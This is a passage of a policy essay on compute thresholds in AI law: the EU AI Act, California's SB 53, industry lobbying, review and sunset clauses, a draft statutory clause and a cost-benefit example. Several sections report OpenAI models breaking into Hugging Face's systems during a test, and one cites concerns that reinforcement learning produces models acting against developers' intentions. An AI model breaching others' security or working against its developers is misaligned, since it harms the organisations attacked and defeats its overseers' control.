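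In its response to the draft guidelines, the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, called the compute threshold rigid but also complained that it would keep shifting, which would make it hard for companies to plan investments (BSA, 2025). The two complaints are compatible if BSA disliked a number that officials could change and companies could not argue with. BSA wanted a qualitative test based on a model's core capabilities instead. But such a test would also give officials a lot of discretion, and a company could not calculate the result before training.

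Industry, two of the largest member states and the Commission's outside experts all wanted a higher compute threshold, so if Stigler's theory were the whole explanation, the Commission would have raised it by now. Fear of blame probably helps explain why it has not. When the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, for which the standards did not yet exist, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", as Armangau reports. A tenfold increase in the threshold would invite the same criticism.

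Limited staff could be a reason either to raise an outdated threshold or to keep it. A higher threshold would give the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit fewer models to oversee, but someone would have to prepare and defend the change. A regulator can also keep the threshold and limit its own work by concentrating on the largest models, though companies behind the frontier still have to comply.

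### The Attorney General's lost power

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that legislators had removed the Attorney General's power from SB 53, along with several other provisions, "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. The public documents do not show who asked for the power to be removed, but the change looks like a response to industry pressure.

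BSA, whose members included OpenAI and Microsoft, was one of the opponents. In a letter of 21 August 2025, it raised five main objections, including that the independent audit requirement was premature and that the incident reporting rules were vague (BSA, 2025). Legislators then dropped the audits and narrowed the list of incidents. BSA mentioned the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer only in passing and did not object to it.

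A year earlier, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, objected to this kind of power in a letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047. It called the bill's thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and argued that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed number would soon cover many start-ups. It also objected that a new state agency could change the thresholds with "far too much unchecked discretion" and might use this power to cover more start-ups.

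The firm compared SB 1047 with the export limits of the 1990s, which it said would apply to today's smartphones. The comparison weakens the firm's argument, because officials kept those limits from applying to smartphones by repeatedly raising them, and the firm opposed giving California's agency the same power. The firm invested in companies below the bill's threshold, so it reasonably worried that the agency could lower it. The final version of the bill answered part of the objection by listing factors that the agency had to consider.

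Start-ups had less to fear from official discretion under SB 53, because the Attorney General could not extend the law to companies with few resources or to those behind the frontier. The power to change who the law covered mainly affected the largest developers. It could have subjected them to a new definition based on capability, but it could also have helped them by raising an outdated compute threshold. If they did ask for the power to be removed, they preferred a known threshold to the chance of a better one, as Pierson's theory would suggest.

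CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still objected after the change. In a joint letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, they argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model and said the $500 million revenue condition left such developers out. CCIA Europe later made the same argument in Brussels, calling company size a "deeply flawed" proxy for risk.

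The argument has merit, and the state's own expert report had made it. But CCIA wanted Europe's threshold to cover fewer models and California's to cover more companies. Both changes would have helped its large members, the first by reducing their duties and the second by giving smaller competitors the same duties. The trade groups also complained about the burden on innovative companies, but dropping the revenue condition would have increased that burden.

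### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Between the lobbying and the request, two of its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

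OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It described such incidents narrowly, as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising that organisation's confidential information, much as had happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Press accounts of the request mention no change to the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI had little reason to care about the threshold because its leading models were well above it.

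Because OpenAI's safeguards were costly and stricter than the law required, it had a strong commercial reason to want its rivals to match them. On the simplest version of Pierson's theory, by contrast, a company that has already built a compliance system should prefer to leave the rules alone. OpenAI said that its safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, so a developer with a fixed computing budget would have to cut that work by about a sixth to make room for such monitoring.

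Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought the costs might be harder for competitors to absorb than for OpenAI. If legislators applied SB 53's revenue condition to the new duties, it would limit this effect, because most of the duties would fall on companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford them. A smaller company would face the full cost only when it had grown large enough to compete.

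The request has other possible explanations. OpenAI needed to reassure regulators and investors after the break-in, and it may have concluded that the law had a dangerous gap. Any of these motives would have led to the same statement. Support for a rule that burdened OpenAI more than its competitors would be better evidence of a concern for safety, but OpenAI had already taken on most of the duties it requested.

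The timing fits Weaver's theory better than any account of gradual lobbying. Industry pressure had removed several of SB 53's stronger provisions in 2025, and then one visible accident led a former opponent to ask for new ones. But the accident drew attention to security and reporting, which could be addressed without discussing the compute threshold. An accident involving a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 10^24 operations, might lead to that discussion.

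OpenAI's wider strategy could also make the threshold harder to change. In the same LinkedIn post, the company supported "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the basis for a national standard. If Congress copied the states' definition, 10^26 would return to federal policy, this time in a statute. California would then have even less reason to adopt a different figure.

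### Company policies change easily

The theories fail most clearly for the companies' own policies. Anthropic has revised its policy about every four months on average, even though it had built tests and safeguards around its thresholds and trained staff to use them, as a company does for a legal threshold. If that work were enough to keep a threshold in place, Anthropic's thresholds would have changed far less.

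Companies do not need outside agreement to change their own safety policies. Anthropic, for example, does not have to persuade a legislature or get its competitors to adopt its definitions. It therefore seems that laws change slowly mainly because many people have to agree, and less because of the burden of adapting to new rules. The AI chip limits and the EU guidelines also fit this explanation, since a single body could change each of them and did.

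Easy revision lets a company correct mistakes. Anthropic removed a safeguard requirement for self-replicating models after 13 months because it decided that it had misjudged the danger, whereas the EU has kept a threshold that its own outside experts advised it to raise. But the company also pays for the safeguards and loses time if a threshold delays a release, so it has an incentive to weaken its policy. Stigler worried that industries would capture their regulators, and a company that sets its own thresholds is already its own regulator.

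Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without the law, competition might push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its September analysis. California passed the law that month, but it largely lets companies decide how demanding their policies are. Five months later Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back if its safeguards were inadequate, even if other developers did not, and gave competition as the reason. It did not cut back on disclosure, since its new policy added regular reports on risk.

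Companies sometimes use this freedom to tighten their rules. Google DeepMind added thresholds for manipulation and deception, and OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for hacking before any of its models reached it. Self-interest is therefore a poor predictor of any single revision, though it better predicts revisions where a lot of money is at stake, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to act even if other companies did not.

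Frequent changes also make a policy harder for outsiders to check. Because the EU's 10^25 threshold has not changed, anyone can compare it with the models of 2026 and see that it is out of date. Anthropic's threshold for automated research had three definitions of a doubling in progress between February and July 2026. An outside reviewer who started work in February would have had to check twice whether the evidence still applied.

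## Review clauses, delegated updates and sunset dates

Legislators who expect a threshold to go out of date can write its revision into the law by ordering a review, letting an agency change the number, setting an expiry date, letting developers contest the result, or tying the threshold to a formula. The choice matters most when nobody acts, because the old threshold stays in force if an agency misses a review, the law ends if a legislature misses a renewal, and a formula keeps changing the threshold even after the formula has stopped making sense.

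### Stating the purpose

With a purpose statement, whoever updates the threshold knows which models the law should cover. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest wording for one in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their personal comments on a draft of California's expert report. One sample would let a regulator extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase" a named risk. Another would have the regulator exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk to public health and safety.

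The first sample would not settle the dispute over the EU threshold because it joins two aims with "or". A regulator could cite the most advanced models to justify raising the threshold, or the named risk to justify lowering it. A purpose statement gives clear guidance only if it sets one aim or ranks the two. California's SB 53 has a single aim, to track the frontier, but this steers its reviewers away from smaller dangerous models.

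A purpose statement also gives courts a limit to enforce. Legislators often worry that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots, and a court could strike down an update that went that far. Arnold and Bernardo name two other obstacles to updating. Companies fear sudden changes, and state agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to update the rules well. A purpose statement does little to solve either problem, so they also recommend predictable review dates, a list of evidence to consider, and enough money and outside expertise for the agency.

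### Reviews that only advise

In an advisory review, the law names a reviewer, a date and factors to consider. The reviewer collects evidence and reports to the legislature, which decides whether to amend the law. California's Department of Technology is the reviewer under SB 53. Such a review can fail if nobody carries it out or acts on its findings.

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that had avoided both failures. They collected 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened, or because it involved nothing of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Other agencies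 had changed rules without gathering new evidence, or had gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

Five of the 32 programmes passed, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials, so this is not a reliable success rate for review clauses in general. Even so, the many unkept promises are a reason to doubt any law that relies on a review date alone.

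The air quality programme is the most useful model for AI. Since 1980, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials decide whether to change the standard. The agency often missed its deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued. But the reviews led the agency to tighten some standards and relax others.

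The reviews also changed which airborne particles the agency measured. It first limited all suspended particles because the early concern was visible smoke. Research then linked the harm more closely to small particles, so the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5. The equivalent in AI law would be replacing FLOP with a measure that corresponds more closely to danger. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review creates demand for this kind of research, since few people will fund studies of a question that officials consider settled.

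All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rule. In aviation, an independent board investigates accidents and makes recommendations to the regulator, so a crash can prompt a change at any time. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 after a public controversy over cargo doors that failed in flight. The agencies had generally not asked for such arrangements.

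More recent evidence also favours a fixed date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of federal agencies, all of which reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". The agencies were judging their own work, but the finding on intervals fits the history of the air quality standards, where a missed deadline gave opponents grounds to sue.

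### Letting an agency change the number

A legislature can instead let an agency make the change itself. For a US federal agency, the usual steps are:

1. Congress passes a statute that authorises the agency to define a term and update the definition.
2. The agency publishes a proposed change and invites comments.
3. It responds to the comments and publishes the final rule.
4. The rule takes effect after at least 30 to 60 days.

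*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that a proposed rule takes several months to several years to become final. White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. A new figure could therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect.

An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did when it waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. Congress can also authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, or it can set a deadline for the final version. These options don't help if the agency never starts, as happened with the Commerce Department and the 10^26 figure.

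Courts can also strike down an update. Until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because it was reasonable. A court today would choose the better reading itself and could reject the department's definition.

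If a statute on "frontier models" did not expressly let an agency define the term, every update to the definition would risk the same kind of lawsuit. Express authority solves that problem, but if it covers only the compute figure, the agency may not be able to switch to another measure.

A switch could also fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The revisions that new technology makes most necessary are the easiest to challenge on this ground. Suppose Congress creates a licensing scheme and lets an agency set its "technical conditions", and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Someone then invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court could rule that Congress never clearly authorised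 the extension.

A court could also strike down a statute for delegating very broad powers. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes in only two cases, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but the court kept the existing one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. A clear purpose statement would help a statute pass either test. These doctrines apply to federal agencies, and state courts have their own rules on delegation.

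### Delegated acts in the EU

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by delegated act. The procedure, set out in Article 97 of the act and in the EU treaties, has four steps:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, at the same time.
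3. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the Commission's text, so they cannot use a change in the threshold to reopen the rest of the law. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

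The EU treaties do not allow a delegated act to alter the "essential elements" of a law, which the EU's Court of Justice understands as those requiring political choices. Moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP should be lawful, since Article 51(3) expressly provides for amending it. The article also lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so the Commission could add a capability test. It would have more trouble defending an act that removed compute from the law altogether. The same goes for a threshold so high that no model could reach it, because that would in effect abolish a category that Parliament and the Council created.

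The procedure is fairly quick once it begins, but only the Commission can begin it. Article 51(3) requires a change only "when necessary" and sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Parliament or a member state could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but would have to show that the need for a change was clear enough to leave the Commission no choice.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. US states typically set that date four to twelve years ahead, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University. Legislative staff or state auditors usually review the law beforehand and recommend renewing it, changing it or letting it expire.

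Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* how sunset dates shift power. Opponents need a majority to repeal a permanent law, but they only have to block the renewal of an expiring one. If an entire AI safety law had a sunset date, developers who disliked it could wait for it to expire, and its supporters would have to win the same vote again every few years. If only the threshold expired, the duties would remain but nobody would know which models they covered.

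The argument for sunset dates is that legislators will know more when they have to decide again. Ranchordás (2015) argues that regulators who cannot predict how a technology will develop should consider temporary rules, which they can test and review systematically. A "sunrise clause" instead delays a rule's start so that companies can prepare. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems work similarly. These are arguments about how to design rules, and the evidence that legislators use the extra time well is weak.

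Gersen combines a history of temporary laws with a case study of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to share insurers' losses for three years. A temporary programme suited the problem, since nobody could yet estimate the risk. But the industry's witnesses told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, although the industry had sought similar help with natural disasters for years. Experience from the three years may also have been misleading, because companies can behave differently when they know a programme is temporary. Gersen called the results "somewhat mixed". Congress has renewed the programme repeatedly, most recently in 2019, when it set the expiry date at the end of 2027.

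When a sunset clause fails, it is usually because the law is renewed routinely. The first US state passed a sunset law for government agencies in 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws soon lost support because the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the early reviews probably removed some agencies of little value, and the survivors then learned how to pass. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that sunset clauses often fail to stop emergency laws from continuing and that their success depends heavily on the quality of the reviews. An international survey by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found only limited effects on regulatory burdens. Kysar (2011) concluded that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

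The Cicero Institute's recent *New Research* is much more positive, reporting that sunset laws for agencies raised US states' economic output per person by roughly 27 to 60 percent over time. If so, states without such laws would be at least a fifth poorer than they could have been, which seems far too large an effect for agency reviews. The estimate probably reflects other differences between the states.

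Studies also disagree on whether an expiry date makes a law easier to pass. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–2008 and estimated that a sunset had an average effect of 60 percent on a bill's chance of passing, but only about 20 percent for the bills that had one. They used the number of children each legislator had to separate cause from effect, which works only if family size affects a bill's chances solely through the choice of a sunset. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws with no sunset, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives did not respond in the same way to liberal ones. The two studies measured different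 things, since members of the public do not bargain over bills as legislators do.

*Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) notes that there are still few empirical studies of temporary laws. Those that exist give little reason to put an expiry date on a whole AI law as a way to keep its threshold up to date.

### Letting a developer rebut the threshold

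A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU AI Act, lets regulators correct misclassifications one model at a time without changing the numerical threshold. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer can submit evidence that the model does not pose the risk, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

Presumptions suit a crude measure because the developer has the most information about its own model and a strong reason to present it. But developers will only argue that the threshold covers too much, and nobody will volunteer evidence that a model below it is dangerous. A small company may also find it cheaper to comply than to argue, in which case the regulator never hears about the mistake.

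Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a model could be exempted much later, for example after months of use without materially adding to a particular risk, or once people have stopped using it. That would help with the old, mid-sized models that now make up much of the EU's list. If a regulator kept exempting models trained with 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP after successful rebuttals, it would also have good evidence for raising the threshold.

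### Thresholds that move by formula

A formula can update which models a law covers without anyone having to decide. Erben and colleagues considered a rule for the EU that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. A law could also cover a fixed number of the most advanced models or raise its threshold by a fixed factor each year.

Suppose a regulator applies the one-tenth formula every 1 January to the largest run each developer has disclosed, and developer A has finished a run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP but has not yet announced it.

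| | If A waits until February | If A discloses in December |
|---|---|---|
| A's largest known run | 3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Other developers' largest runs | 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 × 10^27 | 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 × 10^27 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the median run | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Suppose that A also sells a smaller model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a start-up sells one trained with 4 × 10^26. If A discloses its new run in December, the law covers neither of these models for the next year, but if A waits until February, it covers both. A can therefore free its own smaller model from the law, or keep the start-up's model under it, by choosing when to disclose the run. A could also influence the result through how it estimates compute. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard methods can differ by up to a factor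 of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

Using the median of the five developers' largest runs removes this opportunity, because A's run is above the median either way. Two or three developers would have to change their disclosures to move the median much. The regulator could also require confidential reports of every large run, but then companies could not check or predict the threshold.

Ranking models by training compute has similar problems. If the law covers the top 15, a developer that releases three versions of its largest model pushes two other models off the list. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count closely related versions as one model and decide how closely related they must be.

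A fixed yearly increase in the threshold is easy to predict and nobody can manipulate it, but it assumes that training runs will keep growing at the same rate. If the largest run starts at ten times the threshold, and the law raises the threshold fourfold each year while the largest run only doubles, the ratio between them halves annually. After about 3.3 years, the largest run falls below the threshold and the law no longer covers any model.

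All these formulas follow the size of training runs, so they normally raise the threshold and miss models that become dangerous through better algorithms. An early version of California's SB 1047, from May 2024, was meant to catch such models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less compute. But hardly any models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, so there was little to compare new ones with. Legislators later replaced the provision with the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed the bill instead.

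Under US chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the country, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and gets extra scrutiny. An AI law could similarly cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once officials understood their risks. Someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, so the process would not be fully automatic.

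### A draft clause

The following clause is for a national law that requires developers to test powerful models and report the results. It combines the provisions that have worked best elsewhere.

1. This section applies to models that may substantially increase the risk of mass casualties or serious damage to critical infrastructure, however their developers trained them.
2. Until the Agency decides otherwise, a model falls under this section if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
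3. The Agency may raise or lower this threshold or replace it with another measure, including the results of capability tests. Its changes in any one year may not more than triple the number of developers covered.
4. By 1 March each year, a technical panel shall publish its evidence on how well the threshold serves the purpose in paragraph 1, and recommend a threshold. The panel shall examine models on both sides of the existing one. The Agency shall accept, amend or reject the recommendation by 1 June and publish its reasons.
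5. If the panel finds strong evidence that a model outside the threshold fits paragraph 1, the Agency may immediately apply this section to that model and to others with similar capabilities. The order ends after 180 days unless the Agency confirms it after public comment.
6. If the Agency has not decided by 1 June, the panel's recommendation takes effect on 1 September. If the panel has made no recommendation, the existing threshold stays in force and any affected person may ask a court to order the review.

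The purpose in paragraph 1 is to cover dangerous models rather than the largest ones, so the Agency would lower the threshold as algorithms improved and could raise it if better defences made an old capability harmless. The starting figure is no better supported than it was in 2023, but it is included because developers already know how to calculate it, and testing and reporting are light enough duties to be triggered by a rough measure.

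Paragraph 3 expressly allows a change of measure, which a court might otherwise block. Under US computer export controls, such a change took more than ten years. The limit on new developers is meant to address the fear of overreach. It could prove too strict if a dangerous capability spread quickly, and the legislature would then have to act.

The panel in paragraph 4 separates assessing the evidence from changing the rule, as do all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified. It needs access to incident reports and its own money for testing, because developers have no reason to send it evidence about models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year. The clause provides for one a year, because training runs typically take two to six months and developers need a stable threshold while they plan. However, the largest runs may grow four- to fivefold between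 reviews. To reduce surprises, the panel could publish the range it expects for the following year, as Erben and colleagues also suggest.

The emergency route in paragraph 5 covers cases like a small model that turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. An expiry date is useful here because the order affects only a few models, and the Agency, which wants the order to continue, also has the evidence. Six months should be enough to take comments and confirm or drop the order.

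Paragraph 6 is the most unusual part because an official who disagrees with the panel has to reject its recommendation openly. Most existing laws keep the old threshold when officials do nothing, so inaction is the easiest choice. In the United States, the head of the Agency would need the power to appoint, remove and overrule the panel's members. The Supreme Court relied on powers of this kind in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), when it upheld a system in which an expert panel decides which preventive health services insurers must cover. The statute would also have to let the panel's public consultation replace the Agency's. An EU version would need a different default, because only the Commission can adopt a delegated act. Parliament and the Council could write a formula into the law, such as a tenth of the median run, to apply whenever the Commission missed its deadline. But that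 formula would follow the largest models, so the default would serve a different purpose from the rest of the clause.

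## Whether to act on an imperfect measure or wait

Legislators must decide whether to adopt a number before anyone has validated it, even though a good revision clause can limit the damage if the number is bad. In the November 2026 Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, regulating too early may lock in policies that do not work, while regulating too late "could leave society vulnerable to serious risks".

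### The case for acting early

Researchers could directly validate a threshold for biological weapons only after real attacks, once they knew which models had helped. Hacking is easier to study, but some of the clearest evidence came from an accident, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for using compute to look for dangerous abilities before they cause harm. A regulator would set the threshold just above the largest existing models and test every model that crossed it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold and test the next generation. As in Heim and Koessler's scheme, compute would only have to identify the models where a new danger was likely to appear first.

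That was a reasonable use of compute in 2024, when the most capable language models were usually the ones trained with the most compute, but it is less reasonable now. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A threshold that a regulator had kept raising would not have covered those models.

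Acting early also produces evidence for a better measure. With reports on dozens of models, a regulator could compare training compute with test results and incidents, which developers do not reliably publish on their own. The EU began collecting such information using a compute threshold that nobody had validated. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and a slower pace. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what he proposed had been EU law since August 2025. A regulator would also have to test some models below the threshold, because the reports would leave them out. Dangerous models are probably rare, so a random sample would seldom include one. The regulator would do better to test the small models with the highest benchmark scores.

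Transformer adds that critics overlook the cost of the alternative. Without a filter, a government that wanted to test models for dangerous abilities would have to require tests for every new one, which many start-ups could not afford. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted about ten times as many models above 10^23 FLOP as above 10^25, which suggests how much work a filter can save.

Critics can answer that governments need not require tests at all, since the main developers have their own policies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) doubts that those policies are enough. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over two years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy changes support much of that charge, although OpenAI also tightened some of its rules. This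 is an argument for binding safeguards, but it has little bearing on how to choose the models that need them.

### The case for waiting

Few officials can assess an advanced model, and a poor threshold wastes their time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that as more models cross a compute threshold, regulators will have less attention for the most serious risks. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit may already have this problem. A threshold can also direct experts to the wrong models. If McCandlish's figures include every stage of training, as the compute totals in the state laws do, those laws leave out most of the 2026 models from one of the three leading developers. California officials would then be reading reports on larger but possibly weaker models.

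A threshold can also change how developers build models. A recent proposal from OpenAI shows how. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, the error in predicting text after the first phase of training, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Each developer could commit not to go below a certain loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

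- it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning;
- a developer can make the loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model;
- a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's o3 gets 149 on Anthropic's internal capability score and GPT-4.5 gets 137, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also reports evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, so a safety rule that pushed developers towards reinforcement learning could increase the danger. This is still a prediction, and how far developers would go depends on what the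 limit triggers, since many would redesign a training run to avoid a halt but hardly any would do so to avoid filing a report.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that measuring danger directly would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

A bad rule can also make later rules harder to pass. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz used the computer export limits of the 1990s as an argument against SB 1047, but the firm had many other objections, so this is modest evidence. There is more evidence that bad thresholds are hard to remove. The United States took over ten years to replace MTOPS, and three states now use the 10^26 figure from an executive order that is no longer in force.

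These are good reasons to wait only if somebody uses the time to validate a better measure. Almost two years after the White House adopted the figure of 10^26 operations, Ball and Ramakrishnan knew of no research showing that models above it were especially likely to be dangerous. Waiting also does not guarantee a more careful rule. The federal government had no compute threshold in force in June 2026, and when officials became worried about two of Anthropic's models, they restricted those two by name.

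### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models a year, of which five are hazardous. A regulator uses a compute threshold to select 40 models for review, at $1 million each, and the reviews catch four of the five. The break-even point is:

harm each catch must avert = models reviewed × cost per review ÷ hazardous models caught

The reviews cost $40 million, so they are worthwhile if each hazardous model they catch averts at least $10 million in expected harm. A few years later, training runs have grown and algorithms have improved. The same threshold now selects 200 models but only one of the five hazardous ones, because the other four now need less compute. The reviews are then worthwhile only if catching that one model averts at least $200 million in expected harm.

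Whether the screen is still worth its cost depends on how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. If a hazardous model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a review halves that chance, each hazardous model caught averts $50 million in expected harm. The original screen averts $200 million in expected harm and costs $40 million, while the outdated one averts $50 million and costs $200 million. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100, each hazardous model caught would avert $500 million, and even the outdated screen would be better than no screen.

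But the old threshold would be no better value than having no threshold. Reviewing all 1,000 models would cost $1 billion and catch all five hazardous ones, the same $200 million per catch. Transformer's argument about the cost of testing every model was sound at the start, when expanding from 40 reviews to 1,000 would have cost another $960 million and caught only one more model. After this much drift, the argument no longer supports keeping the old threshold.

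The example also shows how much evidence can be worth. At $50 million per catch, the original screen gains $160 million a year and the outdated one loses $150 million. Reports that led the regulator to fix the threshold a year sooner would therefore be worth $310 million.

Now suppose the law bans every model above the threshold instead of sending it for review. The main cost is then the loss of harmless models, each worth, say, $500 million to its developer and users.

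| Rule | Models covered | Hazardous models caught | Total cost | Harm each catch must avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, at adoption | 40 | 4 of 5 | $40 million | $10 million |
| Review, after drift | 200 | 1 of 5 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Review of every model | 1,000 | 5 of 5 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Ban, at adoption | 40 | 4 of 5 | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Ban, after drift | 200 | 1 of 5 | $99.5 billion | $99.5 billion |

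If an accident would do $100 billion in harm, the original review is worth its cost when a hazardous model has at least a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing one. The original ban is worth its cost only if that chance is at least 4.5%, even assuming the ban removes the danger completely. After drift, the ban is worth its cost only if the accident is almost certain. Someone who fears the deaths of billions of people will put the harm far above $100 billion and may accept a ban at much lower odds. But the outdated ban would still let through four of the five hazardous models, so that person has the most reason to want a different threshold.

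### Light duties and combined measures

These figures support starting with light duties. Heim and Koessler recommend this, as does Transformer. But duties can get heavier while the threshold stays the same. The 10^26 threshold was used first in a reporting rule and then, less than 15 months later, in an export licensing rule. A legislature could guard against this by requiring a new finding that the threshold is good enough before anyone attaches a heavier duty to it.

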